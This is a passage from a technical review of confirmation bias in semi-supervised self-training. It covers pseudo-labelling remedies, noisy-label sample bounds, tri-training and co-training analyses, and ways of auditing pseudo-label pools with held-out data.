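Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, gave the standard demonstration of confirmation bias. They kept the labels of only 500 CIFAR-10 training images and treated the rest as unlabelled. They trained a network on the labelled images for 10 passes, then used it to give every unlabelled image a soft label. They continued training it on all the images for 400 passes, replacing the pseudo-labels with new predictions after each pass. They used no confidence threshold.

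Soft labels alone would do little to make the network's predictions more confident, but the training loss also contained a term that concentrated each prediction on one class. Another term penalized putting all the images in the same class.

The team then tested two remedies. The first, mixup, trains the network on blended pairs of examples:

$$x=\delta x_p+(1-\delta)x_q,\qquad y=\delta y_p+(1-\delta)y_q$$

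With δ = 0.7, a picture of a robin and a picture of a blackbird become one overlaid image labelled 0.7 robin and 0.3 blackbird. A network trained to predict such mixtures is less likely to give extreme probabilities. The second remedy guarantees a minimum number of labelled examples in each mini-batch, the group of examples used in a single training step. With 500 labels and batches of 100, an average batch held about one labelled image. The team set the minimum at 16.

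The table gives the error on validation images, in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

With 500 labels, each remedy alone removed a large part of the error, and the two together removed about three quarters of it. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, naive pseudo-labelling already worked fairly well, and the minimum added little to mixup. Raising the minimum further did not help. With mixup and 500 labels, a minimum of 64 gave an error of 19.40%, perhaps because the network saw the same few images too often.

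A network trained on the 500 labelled images alone had an error of 43.64%, so naive pseudo-labelling may have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. The comparison is rough because that network was scored on different images and had extra safeguards against overfitting. How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. With both remedies, a different design, Wide ResNet-28-2, still had an error of 29.50%. Randomly disabling 10% of certain internal units during training lowered the error to 14.14%, but disabling 30% gave 30.56%.

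### Measuring certainty on wrong predictions

A high error rate does not by itself show that a network has grown surer of its mistakes. Arazo and colleagues therefore measured certainty on wrong predictions directly. After each pass $t$, they took the $M_t$ examples that the network got wrong and calculated

$$r_t=-\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x_m)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $p_c(x_m)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for example $x_m$. The measure is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly, and rises as some of the probabilities approach zero. With three bird species, the minimum is 1.10. A wrong prediction with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 scores 1.15, and one with 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 scores 2.72.

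The model became much more certain of its wrong predictions during naive pseudo-labelling. Mixup reduced this certainty, and with 500 labels so did setting a minimum number of labelled images. These results link the high error rates to the model confirming its own mistakes, although one experiment of this kind cannot show how much of the error the rising certainty caused.

The calculation needs true labels, because nothing else identifies the wrong predictions. Arazo and colleagues had them only because CIFAR-10 is fully labelled and they hid most of the labels themselves. Averaging over all the unlabelled examples would mix errors with correct predictions, for which rising certainty is desirable. The true labels should also belong to examples outside the training set. *CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026) tested a network that assigns a category to every pixel of an image. The network's confident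 predictions were correct 98.4% of the time on labelled images used for training, but 89.3% of the time on held-out images.

Even with true labels, the measure can fall while the error rate stays the same, because it is an average over errors and doesn't reflect how many there are. It also depends heavily on the probabilities of the least likely classes. For example, two wrong predictions can both give their top class a probability of 0.96, but one that splits the remainder evenly scores 2.62, while one that gives a single species only 0.0001 scores 4.16.

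### How weak classes fall further behind

Confirmation bias affects some classes much more than others. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the share of each class that receives wrong pseudo-labels and divided it into two parts. Data bias is the share that is wrong before self-training starts, and training bias is the change that self-training then makes to that share. Data bias depends on which examples are labelled and on the network's starting parameters. With four labelled images per class on CIFAR-100, accuracy on a class such as cattle could change greatly with the choice of those four images.

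When Chen and colleagues applied FixMatch, accuracy rose from 60% to 80% on some classes and fell from 15% to 0% on others. In their terms, the classes that improved had a data bias of 40 points and a training bias of −20, while those that got worse had a data bias of 85 points and a training bias of +15. Correct pseudo-labels outweigh the wrong ones when they are the majority, but when only 15% are correct, training teaches the network to assign the class's examples to other classes, and the few correct labels cannot reverse this.

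Overall accuracy can rise despite the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. Starting from a pre-trained network, FixMatch scored 53.1% across all 100 classes, up from 48.2% with the labelled images alone, but its accuracy on its 20 worst classes averaged 1.0%. It used pseudo-labels for more than 70% of the unlabelled images on average, and the accuracy of those labels eventually fell below 60%.

Debiased Self-Training weakens the loop by using separate heads to produce pseudo-labels and to learn from them. A head is the final layer or layers that turn the network's internal features into class scores. The first head produces the pseudo-labels and trains only on the labelled images. The second trains on the pseudo-labels and is discarded when training ends. A wrong pseudo-label therefore cannot directly change the head that produced it, but it can still affect that head indirectly, because training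 the second head also changes the features that both heads use.

Separate heads raised accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6%. Two heads that labelled images for each other reached only 53.4%, so the gain did not come from having a second head alone. A further step, aimed at data bias, raised accuracy to 70.4%, a larger gain than separating the heads gave. This step trains another head to fit the labelled images while making its predictions differ as much as possible from the current pseudo-labels, then adjusts the features until even this head does well. Accuracy on the 20 worst classes rose to 28.5% with separate heads and 34.5% with the full method.

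### Shorter training between labelling phases

Giving the model less time to fit its own labels also weakens the loop. In the speech study *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, pseudo-labels were most stable with 10 epochs, or passes through the data, between labelling phases, and deteriorated with 50. Three epochs sometimes did better than 10 in late rounds. The large fall in F1 score described earlier occurred when only 1% of the emphasis data had human labels. On the emotion task, the model trained for 50 epochs per round ended below its starting accuracy at every seed-set size.

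This loop had no confidence filter. In each round the team froze the model, searched for the label that let the model best reproduce each recording, and then trained the same model further on all the results. Errors can therefore reinforce themselves even without a confidence threshold. Listeners might also not notice the decline. In earlier work that the team cites, listeners rated speech from a model trained on random emphasis labels almost as highly as speech from one trained on pseudo-labels.

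The team did not measure how certain the model was of its wrong labels. The result fits confirmation bias, as well as Sumit and colleagues' finding that a second pass over the same answers causes most of the rise in confidence. But 50 epochs per round is also five times as much training as 10, and the extra training may have shifted the model towards general sound quality and away from the labels.

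### Changing the Noisy Student recipe

Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, in *Design Choices for Enhancing Noisy Student Self-Training*, tried to break the loop by changing Noisy Student one part at a time. They tested six design choices in sequence on three image datasets, each time keeping the option that performed best on most of them. The table shows the chosen options' accuracy (%) on two of the datasets, CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and CIFAR-100 with 10,000.

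| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 83.66 | 63.90 |
| Self-training with soft labels | 86.85 | 62.24 |
| + student starts from an earlier model | 87.45 | 65.86 |
| + fixed share of labelled images per batch | 87.61 | 65.90 |
| + sampling weighted by class size and confidence | 87.95 | 69.53 |
| + filter based on calibrated entropy | 88.52 | 69.84 |
| + larger network for teacher and student | 89.07 | 71.06 |

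On CIFAR-100, even the best student from three rounds of the basic loop did worse, on average, than the model trained on labelled images alone. With hard labels, the best student did worse still, at 59.24%. CIFAR-100 also had the least accurate first teacher of the three datasets, so its pseudo-labels presumably contained the most errors.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that starting the student from an earlier model helped on every dataset. This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, whose students did better from scratch, possibly because Radhakrishnan and colleagues started from whichever earlier model had scored best on validation images. After a bad round, that could be the original teacher, which had never trained on a pseudo-label.

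Fixing the share of labelled images in each batch made little difference, although Arazo and colleagues had found a similar minimum decisive with 500 labels. The two results agree when the number of labels is the same. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, an average batch of 100 already contains about nine labelled images, and Arazo and colleagues gained only 0.26 points from the minimum when they also used mixup.

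The largest later gain, from weighted sampling on CIFAR-100, is harder to interpret because the team also lengthened student training from 100 to 150 epochs at that step. In a final comparison with larger networks, their version scored 76.42% on CIFAR-100 and the original recipe scored 70.53%, although the original also started from a smaller teacher. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute these improvements to reduced confirmation bias, but they report only test accuracy. They did not measure how confident the models were in wrong predictions or count the wrong pseudo-labels, so some of the gains may have other causes.

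### A model that is wrong but unsure

Suppose a model sees a blurred photograph of a starling and assigns probabilities of 0.45 to blackbird, 0.35 to starling and 0.20 to robin. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, the photograph stays out of the training pool. Even if the model makes the same wrong prediction in every later round, it doesn't confirm its mistake, because it never trains on that prediction. The threshold methods reviewed in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) limit confirmation bias by excluding uncertain predictions in this way.

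Without a threshold, the outcome depends on the kind of label. A hard blackbird label pushes the blackbird score up by 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, compared with 0.04 for the young starling, whose score was already 0.96. Training therefore pushes the least certain errors hardest towards certainty. Liu and colleagues warn that this can make early mistakes impossible to recover from. They prefer a loss that lowers entropy directly, because it barely moves predictions that are close to even. With two classes at 0.55 and 0.45, the push from a hard label is 0.45, and the push from the entropy loss is about 0.05.

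A soft label would leave the model as unsure as before. It would also preserve the 0.35 for starling, which is why *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) describes soft labels as informative even when their top class is wrong. The pool would still contain a label that favours the wrong species, so there would be contamination without confirmation bias. A few correctly labelled starlings might reverse it.

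In Arazo and colleagues' experiments with 500 labels, mixup alone made the network less certain of its wrong predictions, but the network still misclassified 32.10% of the validation images. Adding the minimum number of labelled images lowered that certainty only slightly further, but cut the error to 13.68%. Mixup weakened the confirmation but did not supply the correct labels the network needed to change its answers.

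Sumit and colleagues found the same separation between confidence and accuracy in their language model. When they replaced half of each round's answers with correct reference answers, the model finished 19 points underconfident, compared with 4.9 points overconfident under standard self-training. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was almost the same, at 56.9% against 56.7%.

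## How much error a growing pool can carry

The benefit of correct pseudo-labels can outweigh the harm from the wrong ones added with them. Noisy Student, for instance, improved in every round while training on labels that nobody had checked. There are two theoretical explanations. One is that a large number of mostly correct labels makes up for the errors among them, and the other is that correctly labelled examples can correct a mistake on a similar example. Both rest on assumptions that self-training often violates.

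### What a noisy label is worth

The argument from volume starts with *Learning From Noisy Examples*, where Angluin and Laird (1988) asked how many examples a learner needs when some labels are wrong. In their two-class model, a random process flips each label with the same probability $c < 1/2$, whatever the example. The learner has a finite list $H$ of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

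A rule with true error $r$ disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. The probability of this is

$$r(1-c)+(1-r)c = c + r(1-2c)$$

The correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate $c$, and every worse rule disagrees more often. Random noise therefore doesn't change the expected ranking of the rules, a central point in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026). But noise narrows the gaps between their disagreement rates. Without noise, a rule with 10% error disagrees with 10% of the labels and the correct rule with none. With 20% noise, they disagree with 26% and 20% of the labels.

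A narrower gap takes more examples to detect. To avoid picking a rule with error $\varepsilon$ or more, the learner has to estimate every rule's disagreement rate to within half the gap, which is $\varepsilon(1-2c)/2$. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of that precision. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, turns this into

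$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2c)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

With this many examples, the chosen rule has error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Angluin and Laird replace $c$ with an upper bound on the noise rate, since a learner rarely knows the exact rate.

If $N$ is the pool size and $c$ the contamination rate, the pool affects this guarantee only through

$$V = N(1-2c)^2$$

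The pool-value score is the number of clean labels that would give the same guarantee as the pool. A pool of 5,000 labels scores 3,200 with 10% random errors, 1,250 with 25%, and 0 with 50%.

Later bounds need fewer examples but keep the same noise factor, $1/(1-2c)^2$. Angluin and Laird cite a version by Laird in which the number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* (2020) gives a bound of this kind that also covers some infinite sets of rules.

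### When another batch stops paying

The table applies the score to the four-batch example from earlier and adds a fifth batch of 1,000 pseudo-labels, 35% of them wrong.

| Round | Batch error | Contamination rate | Pool-value score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0% | 1,000 | – |
| 1 | 4% | 2.0% | 1,843 | +843 |
| 2 | 7% | 3.7% | 2,576 | +733 |
| 3 | 12% | 5.8% | 3,133 | +557 |
| 4 | 20% | 8.6% | 3,428 | +295 |
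| 5 | 35% | 13.0% | 3,286 | −142 |

For four rounds, the pool becomes more useful even as its share of wrong labels grows. With a million candidate rules and $\delta$ = 5%, the guaranteed limit on the error falls from 18.7% at the start to 10.1% after round four. The fifth batch raises it to 10.3%, even though 650 of its 1,000 labels are correct.

To find the break-even point, write the score as $(N-2W)^2/N$, where $W$ is the number of wrong labels. A small batch of $n$ examples with error $e$ adds $n(1-2e)$ to $N-2W$ and $n$ to $N$. Because the numerator is squared, the score rises if twice the proportional growth of $N-2W$ exceeds the proportional growth of $N$:

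$$\frac{2n(1-2e)}{N(1-2c)} > \frac{n}{N} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e < \frac{1+2c}{4}$$

A small batch added to a clean pool must therefore have an error rate below 25%. After round four, the limit is 29.3% for a small batch and 30.2% for a batch of 1,000, because the small-batch approximation is slightly too strict at that size. The limit rises with contamination because a contaminated pool has less value to lose, so a higher limit does not justify relaxing the filter.

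The average error of a batch can also hide labels that lower the score. Suppose that half of the fourth batch has 5% errors and the other half 35%. Adding only the better half gives a score of 3,538, compared with 3,428 for the whole batch. The break-even test only compares adding the whole batch with adding none of it, so a batch can pass even when adding part of it would give a higher score.

### Tri-training's admission rule

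*Tri-training* (Zhou and Li, 2005) builds an algorithm on this score. The algorithm trains three classifiers, each on a different random resample of the seed set. When two agree on an unlabelled example, their shared prediction becomes a pseudo-label for the third, which is then retrained on the seed set and its pseudo-labels. The final prediction is a majority vote.

Let $L_t$ be the set of pseudo-labels that one classifier receives in round $t$, and $e_t$ the estimated share that is wrong. The classifier retrains only if

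$$|L_t| > |L_{t-1}| \quad\text{and}\quad e_t|L_t| < e_{t-1}|L_{t-1}|$$

The pool must receive more pseudo-labels than in the previous round, but fewer wrong ones. Since the seed set stays the same, the score then has to rise.

If there are too many candidates for the second condition, the algorithm keeps a random subset of size

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{e_{t-1}|L_{t-1}|}{e_t} - 1 \right\rceil$$

This subset is larger than the previous set only if $|L_{t-1}| > e_t/(e_{t-1}-e_t)$, and otherwise the classifier skips the update.

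Suppose a classifier had 1,000 pseudo-labels with an 8% error rate in the last round and now has 3,000 candidates with a 5% error rate. Because the number of wrong labels would rise from 80 to 150, tri-training randomly discards all but 1,599 candidates, about 80 of which are wrong. With a seed set of 1,000, the score rises from 1,693 to 2,289. Keeping all 3,000 candidates would have raised it to 3,423, so tri-training's rule is much stricter than the bound it is based on. Random discarding leaves the pseudo-labels' error rate at 5% and lowers the contamination rate only by increasing the seed set's share of the training data.

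The algorithm in *Tri-Training* rebuilds the pseudo-labelled set in each round. The examples in $L_{t-1}$ return to the unlabelled set, and the classifiers label them again. A wrong label remains only if the other two classifiers assign it again.

The estimate of $e_t$ is the weak point. The algorithm takes the seed examples on which two classifiers agree and calculates the share that both get wrong. This assumes the unlabelled examples resemble the seed set. If the seed set contains no young starlings, mistakes on young starlings cannot affect the estimate. The classifiers have also trained on these seed examples, which tends to make the estimate too low.

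The rule can also be too strict in the first round, which has no previous round to compare with. Zhou and Li assumed an initial error of 50% and used it to calculate the size of a hypothetical previous set. Chou, Chang and Wu (2014), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Labeling for Named Entity Extraction based on Tri-Training*, point out that this set has at most five examples if the estimated error in the first round is below 40%. At 10%, the formula allows only four pseudo-labels in the first round, however large the seed set is.

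Chou and colleagues extracted Chinese personal names from news articles, using six datasets of 5,548 to 67,104 labelled sentences. The original starting values gave no improvement on any of them. The researchers replaced the notional product $e_0|L_0|$ with a count of the labelled examples that the third classifier got wrong while the other two agreed. F1 scores then rose by 1.2 to 2.7 points. On the smallest dataset, the training set grew from 4,637 sentences to 25,234, and F1 rose from 0.815 to 0.839.

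### Why the score can mislead

The pool-value score depends only on how many labels are wrong, but structured errors can make a wrong rule fit the labels best. For example, a pool of 5,000 photographs of blackbirds and starlings might have 430 wrong labels and include 500 photographs of young starlings. The table compares the correct rule with one that classifies young starlings as blackbirds and gets everything else right.

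| Where the 430 wrong labels are | Disagreements, correct rule | Disagreements, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | 430 | about 844 |
| All on young starlings | 430 | 70 |

The score is 3,428 in both cases. With ten times as many photographs in the same proportions, the score would be 34,280, and the learner would still choose the wrong rule, which would have 700 disagreements against 4,300 for the correct one. Adding more data in these proportions makes the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule.

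Angluin and Laird gave their own example of this limit. One kind of input makes up 10% of the data and has 60% wrong labels. The other makes up 90% and has 48% wrong labels. The average noise rate is 49.2%, below one half, yet a rule that misclassifies only the rarer kind disagrees with 47.2% of the labels, fewer than the 49.2% for the correct rule.

The guarantee can still hold when the error rate depends on the input. Under what Diochnos describes as Massart noise, the rate may vary between inputs but must stay below a limit that is itself below one half. Most labels are then correct for every kind of input, so the correct rule still has the fewest expected disagreements. But the safe rate to use in the score is the highest rate for any kind of input, not the average. If 45% of the labels are wrong for even one kind of bird, the 5,000 photographs count as only 50 clean labels by this measure.

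*Self-Training of Halfspaces with Generalization Guarantees under Massart Mislabeling Noise Model* (2021) extends this approach to repeated rounds. It treats the pool's noise as any errors in the seed set plus those that each round's classifier adds. For classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, it proves that the final error is no higher than that of the classifier trained on labelled data alone. The young starlings fall outside this noise model because most of their labels are wrong.

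The argument fails for the simplest kind of self-training even if the errors are perfectly random. Suppose the teacher and student choose from the same list of rules, and each picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of its training labels. The teacher already has the fewest possible disagreements with the seed set, and it has none with the pseudo-labels because it produced them. No other rule can do better on the two sets together, so the student can be a copy of the teacher. In that case the score still goes up by hundreds or thousands, but the student is no better than the teacher.

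The bound is of little use for large neural networks. It depends on the number of candidate rules, and a network that can memorise any labelling of 5,000 photographs can represent at least $2^{5000}$ rules. With that many rules and a score of 3,428, the bound on the error is above 100%.

Confidence filters also violate the assumption that training examples come from the same distribution as the examples the model will later face. Training on thousands of clear pictures of adult birds does little to help a model recognise blurred ones. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) avoids the problem by analysing a process that picks unlabelled examples at random. Wang and Zhou argue that their limits also hold where choosing confident examples helps, since less noise cannot make learning harder. That is true of the noise, but a filter also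 changes the mix of examples. They also warn that confident choices may be no better than random ones if the confidence is unreliable.

### How similar examples can correct a mistake

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei et al., 2020) explains how a student can become more accurate than its teacher without any new true labels. The explanation depends on which examples lie near the teacher's mistakes, and it does not require those mistakes to be random.

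Two photographs are neighbours here if a small change, such as a crop or a shift in colour, can turn one into something very close to the other. The student trains on the pseudo-labels and must also learn to give neighbouring photographs the same label, a requirement called consistency. FixMatch and Noisy Student do something similar when they train on distorted images.

Suppose the teacher mislabels 50 photographs that have 200 correctly labelled neighbours. The student could reproduce the 50 errors and label the neighbours correctly, but this breaks consistency. It could extend the error to the neighbours and disagree with 200 pseudo-labels, or correct the 50 errors and disagree with only 50. If the consistency requirement is strong enough, correcting the errors gives the smallest total penalty.

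This works in general under the expansion assumption, which holds that any sizeable group of examples within a class has many neighbours outside the group, so a set of mistakes cannot be isolated from the rest of its class. The theory also needs the classes to be separated, meaning that neighbours seldom belong to different classes. Under these conditions, Wei and colleagues show that a deep network can reach high accuracy with a manageable number of unlabelled examples. That number depends on how smoothly the network responds to changes in its input. Amini and colleagues note that the study also checked the expansion assumption in experiments with a generative model of images.

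*Deep Insights into Noisy Pseudo Labeling on Graph Data* (2023) restates one of the resulting limits on the student's error:

$$\text{error} \le 2(q + A)$$

Here $A$ is the share of examples whose predicted class changes under a small alteration, and $q$ is the largest size at which a group of mistakes may lack enough correctly labelled neighbours. With $q$ = 2% and $A$ = 1%, the student's error is at most 6%, even if the teacher's was much higher. But the analysis covers only one teacher and one student, so it does not guarantee that the mistakes left after one round will have enough correctly labelled neighbours in the next.

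### A group with no correct labels

If ten photographs of young starlings are all neighbours of one another but of nothing else in the collection, a consistent student has to give all ten the same label. The table shows how many pseudo-labels each choice of label would contradict.

| Photographs labelled blackbird | Cost of choosing starling | Cost of choosing blackbird | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
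| 2 of 10 | 2 | 8 | Both errors corrected |
| 6 of 10 | 6 | 4 | Four correct labels overturned |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 0 | Every error kept |

Enforcing consistency imposes the majority label, whether right or wrong. In a pool of 1,000 photographs, the ten errors in the last row give a contamination rate of only 1% and a score of 960, and neither is bad enough to raise suspicion.

Wang and Zhou (2010), in *A New Analysis of Co-Training*, reach a similar condition by treating learning as the spread of labels through a network that links similar examples. An unlabelled example receives the right label only if the correctly labelled examples linked to it have more influence than the incorrectly labelled ones.

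Extra photographs of young starlings partway through growing their adult feathers could connect the isolated group of brown birds to the rest of its class. If the link to the adults is strong, correct labels may spread to the brown birds, but if it is weak, the blackbird label may spread from them to the half-changed birds. Separation is also doubtful here because a young starling looks much like a female blackbird. If the two are neighbours, consistency pulls the starlings towards the wrong class.

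Whole classes can fail in this way on real data. Smith and Conovaloff (2020), in *Building One-Shot Semi-supervised (BOSS) Learning up to Fully Supervised Performance*, trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with a single hand-picked image per class. One set of ten images gave an average accuracy of 72% but 0% on trucks. Pseudo-labels from that model would have left the trucks with almost no correctly labelled neighbours, so repeated relabelling by the same model could not be expected to fix the class. After Smith and Conovaloff replaced the labelled truck and airplane with better examples, accuracy rose to 97% on trucks and from 28% to 80% on airplanes.

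They also planned to reach 90% accuracy before starting further rounds of self-training, because they believed that label noise below 10% does not harm a deep network. This rule of thumb is an informal version of the volume argument and has the same gap. With ten classes of equal size, a model can be 90% accurate and still get every example of one class wrong.

### Two views that err differently

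Co-training uses a second source of information to try to supply the correct labels that an isolated group lacks. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced it for sorting university web pages. One classifier read the words on a page, and the other read the words in links to that page. The phrase "my advisor" in a link, for example, suggests that the page belongs to a member of staff. Each classifier labeled pages for the other, so a page with unhelpful text could still get a label from its links.

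Each of these two descriptions, or views, must be enough to determine the class on its own. Blum and Mitchell also assumed that the views are independent once the class is known. Mistakes made from one view then have no pattern in the other, so they act as random label noise for the other classifier, though the noise rate may differ between the classes. This restores the main assumption of the volume argument. Blum and Mitchell proved that if a type of rule is learnable under random label noise, co-training can turn a weak starting classifier into an arbitrarily accurate one using only unlabelled data.

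Suppose the birdwatching society has a sound recording for each photograph. Of 1,000 starlings, 200 are young, and the photograph classifier labels all 200 as blackbirds. If young and adult starlings sound alike, the sound classifier receives 1,000 similar recordings, 20% of them mislabelled. It learns that this sound usually means a starling and can correct all 200 labels. If young starlings have their own recognisable call, every recording of that call is labelled as a blackbird, and the sound classifier learns the same mistake.

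Blum and Mitchell note that two identical views would be useless. Wang and Zhou's 2017 analysis applies Angluin and Laird's bound to two classifiers that label for each other, and calculates how much they must differ. Suppose that both start with a 10% error. The theorem guarantees an improvement after one round only if the retrained classifier disagrees with the one that labelled for it on more than 15% of examples, which is the labelling classifier's error plus half of the retrained classifier's original error. A student that copies its own teacher cannot meet this condition. Wang and Zhou also prove that disagreement and error level off after a number of rounds, so co-training eventually stops helping.

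Full independence is rare, and Blum and Mitchell themselves questioned how plausible it was for web pages. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced it with a much weaker condition, an earlier form of the expansion assumption. For examples of the class that the algorithm is looking for, it requires

$$\Pr(\text{one view confident}) \ge \alpha\,\min[\Pr(\text{both confident}),\,\Pr(\text{neither confident})]$$

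for some positive $\alpha$, whichever examples each view is confident about. There are then always some examples on which one view can teach the other. In the bird example, each group of similar photographs might be linked to only three groups of similar recordings. Labels would spread from group to group over several rounds, whereas with independent views one round could reach nearly the whole class.

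This proof requires classifiers that are never "confident but wrong", which excludes the main source of contamination. Balcan and colleagues therefore added a rougher analysis of what happens when a small share $\kappa$ of the links joins examples of different classes. Let $p_t$ be the share of positive examples that the algorithm has labelled positive by round $t$, and $f_t$ the share of negative examples that it has labelled positive by mistake. Then

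$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \alpha p_t(1-p_t) + \kappa(f_{t+1}-f_t)$$
$$f_{t+1} = f_t + \alpha f_t(1-f_t) + \kappa(p_{t+1}-p_t)$$

with both shares capped at 1. Correct labels spread through the positive examples, a few cross over, and the mistakes then spread through the negative examples in the same way. The table works this out for equally large classes, with $\alpha$ = 1, $\kappa$ = 1%, and a start from 1% of the positive examples and no mistakes.

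| Round | Positives found | Negatives taken for positives | Error among new labels | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72% | 4% | 7% | 84.4% |
| 8 | 92% | 7% | 15% | 92.6% |
| 9 | 99% | 14% | 49% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 26% | 96% | 87.1% |
| 11 | 100% | 45% | 100% | 77.5% |

Wrong labels accumulate at about the same pace as correct ones but start later. Once the algorithm has found nearly all the positive examples, only mistakes are left to add. Balcan and colleagues calculated that with equal classes, accuracy peaks when $p_t + f_t$ reaches 1, which here happens just after round eight.

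A test of the prediction used artificial data with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative groups in each view, with each group in one view linked to three in the other. The share of links that crossed between classes was 10%, 1% or 0.1%. In all three cases, accuracy rose as the labels spread, then began to fall at roughly the predicted point.

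## Measuring drift with and without true labels

Balcan and colleagues could see accuracy peak and then fall because they had built their data and knew every true label. In an ordinary run, nobody knows the contamination rate or the batch error, so people must estimate them. They can pay an expert to label a sample or use signals that require no new labels, such as how often pseudo-labels change between rounds.

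### Auditing a random sample of the pool

A pool audit estimates the contamination rate directly. An expert draws examples at random from the clean pool, labels each one without seeing its current label, and counts the mismatches. If 10 of 200 labels are wrong, the estimate is 5%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the plausible range. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ examples, it is

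$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. By the pool-value score, a pool of 5,000 labels would then be worth anything from about 3,400 to 4,500 clean ones. Greater precision is expensive. An audit of 800 labels with 40 errors narrows the interval to between 3.7% and 6.7%, so four times the work roughly halves its width.

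An audit can easily miss a small group of errors. If 20 labels in a pool of 10,000 are wrong, a random sample of 200 will include none of them about two-thirds of the time.

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, shows how to use a limited audit well. Four language models read 15,600 company filings and recorded whether each one stated a numerical limit in a debt covenant, a condition that a borrower must meet. Gun sorted the filings into six groups by the pattern of the four answers. Gun then sampled each group separately, drawing more of the 420 audited filings from groups where errors seemed likely or would matter most, and weighted the results by group size.

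The auditors in that study were two other language models, which read the filings in full. They agreed on 410 of the 420, but auditors can be wrong. Gun also labelled 30 clauses with settled answers without seeing those answers, and matched 24, left 4 undecided and disagreed on 2. The interval around an audit covers only sampling error, not the auditor's mistakes. In the bird example, an auditor who can't recognise a young starling would confirm the blackbird label.

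### Auditing the newest batch

An audit of the whole pool is slow to reveal a bad batch of new labels. Suppose a pool holds 9,000 older labels, 2% of them wrong, and the newest round adds 1,000 labels, 20% of them wrong. The pool then has 180 + 200 = 380 wrong labels in 10,000, or 3.8%. An audit of 200 labels would find about 4 errors before the batch was added and about 8 afterwards. The confidence intervals, 0.8% to 5.0% and 2.0% to 7.7%, overlap so much that the tenfold rise in batch error could be mistaken for chance.

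Using the same 200 labels to check the newest batch would reveal about 40 errors, a rate of 20% with an interval of 15% to 26%. Even a sample of 50 with 10 errors would give an interval of 11% to 33%, well above the old rate. A batch audit therefore gives an earlier warning for less money, but someone has to repeat it every round. It also can't find errors that entered earlier, so the pool audit is still necessary.

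### Held-out precision and accuracy by class

A held-out set is labelled once and can be reused over many rounds. To measure pseudo-label precision, the teacher labels the held-out examples as if they were unlabelled, and the usual admission filter selects some of them. Precision is the share of the selected pseudo-labels that match the true labels. One minus the precision estimates the next batch error before any of that batch enters the pool.

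The filter leaves fewer held-out examples for estimating the batch error. If only 100 of 500 pass and 5 of those have wrong labels, the interval for the error runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. With a cumulative pool, the estimate also becomes too optimistic over time, because easy examples leave the unlabelled set first while the held-out set keeps its easy examples. Removing each held-out example once it passes the filter would keep the two sets more alike, but the sample would shrink every round.

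*Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* used held-out label accuracy to choose among rounds, then trained a new model from scratch on the labels from the round with the highest accuracy. The final model kept nothing else from the loop. The held-out set can be small. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), 1% of the training data was enough to locate the peak before performance collapsed.

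Held-out accuracy measures the model rather than its pseudo-labels, and an average across classes can hide one that is failing. In Chen and colleagues' FixMatch runs, overall accuracy improved while accuracy on some classes fell from 15% to 0%, a drop that only per-class accuracy would reveal. Measuring accuracy for each class takes many true labels. If the model correctly predicts 40 of 50 held-out examples of a class, the confidence interval for its accuracy on that class is 67% to 89%, and 50 examples for each of 100 classes means 5,000 labels. Per-class accuracy can also hide poor results on a group within the class, such as young starlings among the adults.

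### The ExiST quality gate

Rahman, Kumar and Maass (2026), in *ExiST*, use held-out measurements as a test that pseudo-labels must pass before self-training begins. They outline 13 to 15 organs in abdominal scans by assigning a class to every voxel, or three-dimensional pixel. They train three networks on the labelled scans from different random starts. Two of them label the unlabelled scans for a student network that has the same random start as the third. They accept a voxel's label only if both labelling networks agree on it with a confidence of at least 0.90 and the voxel isn't at the edge of an organ.

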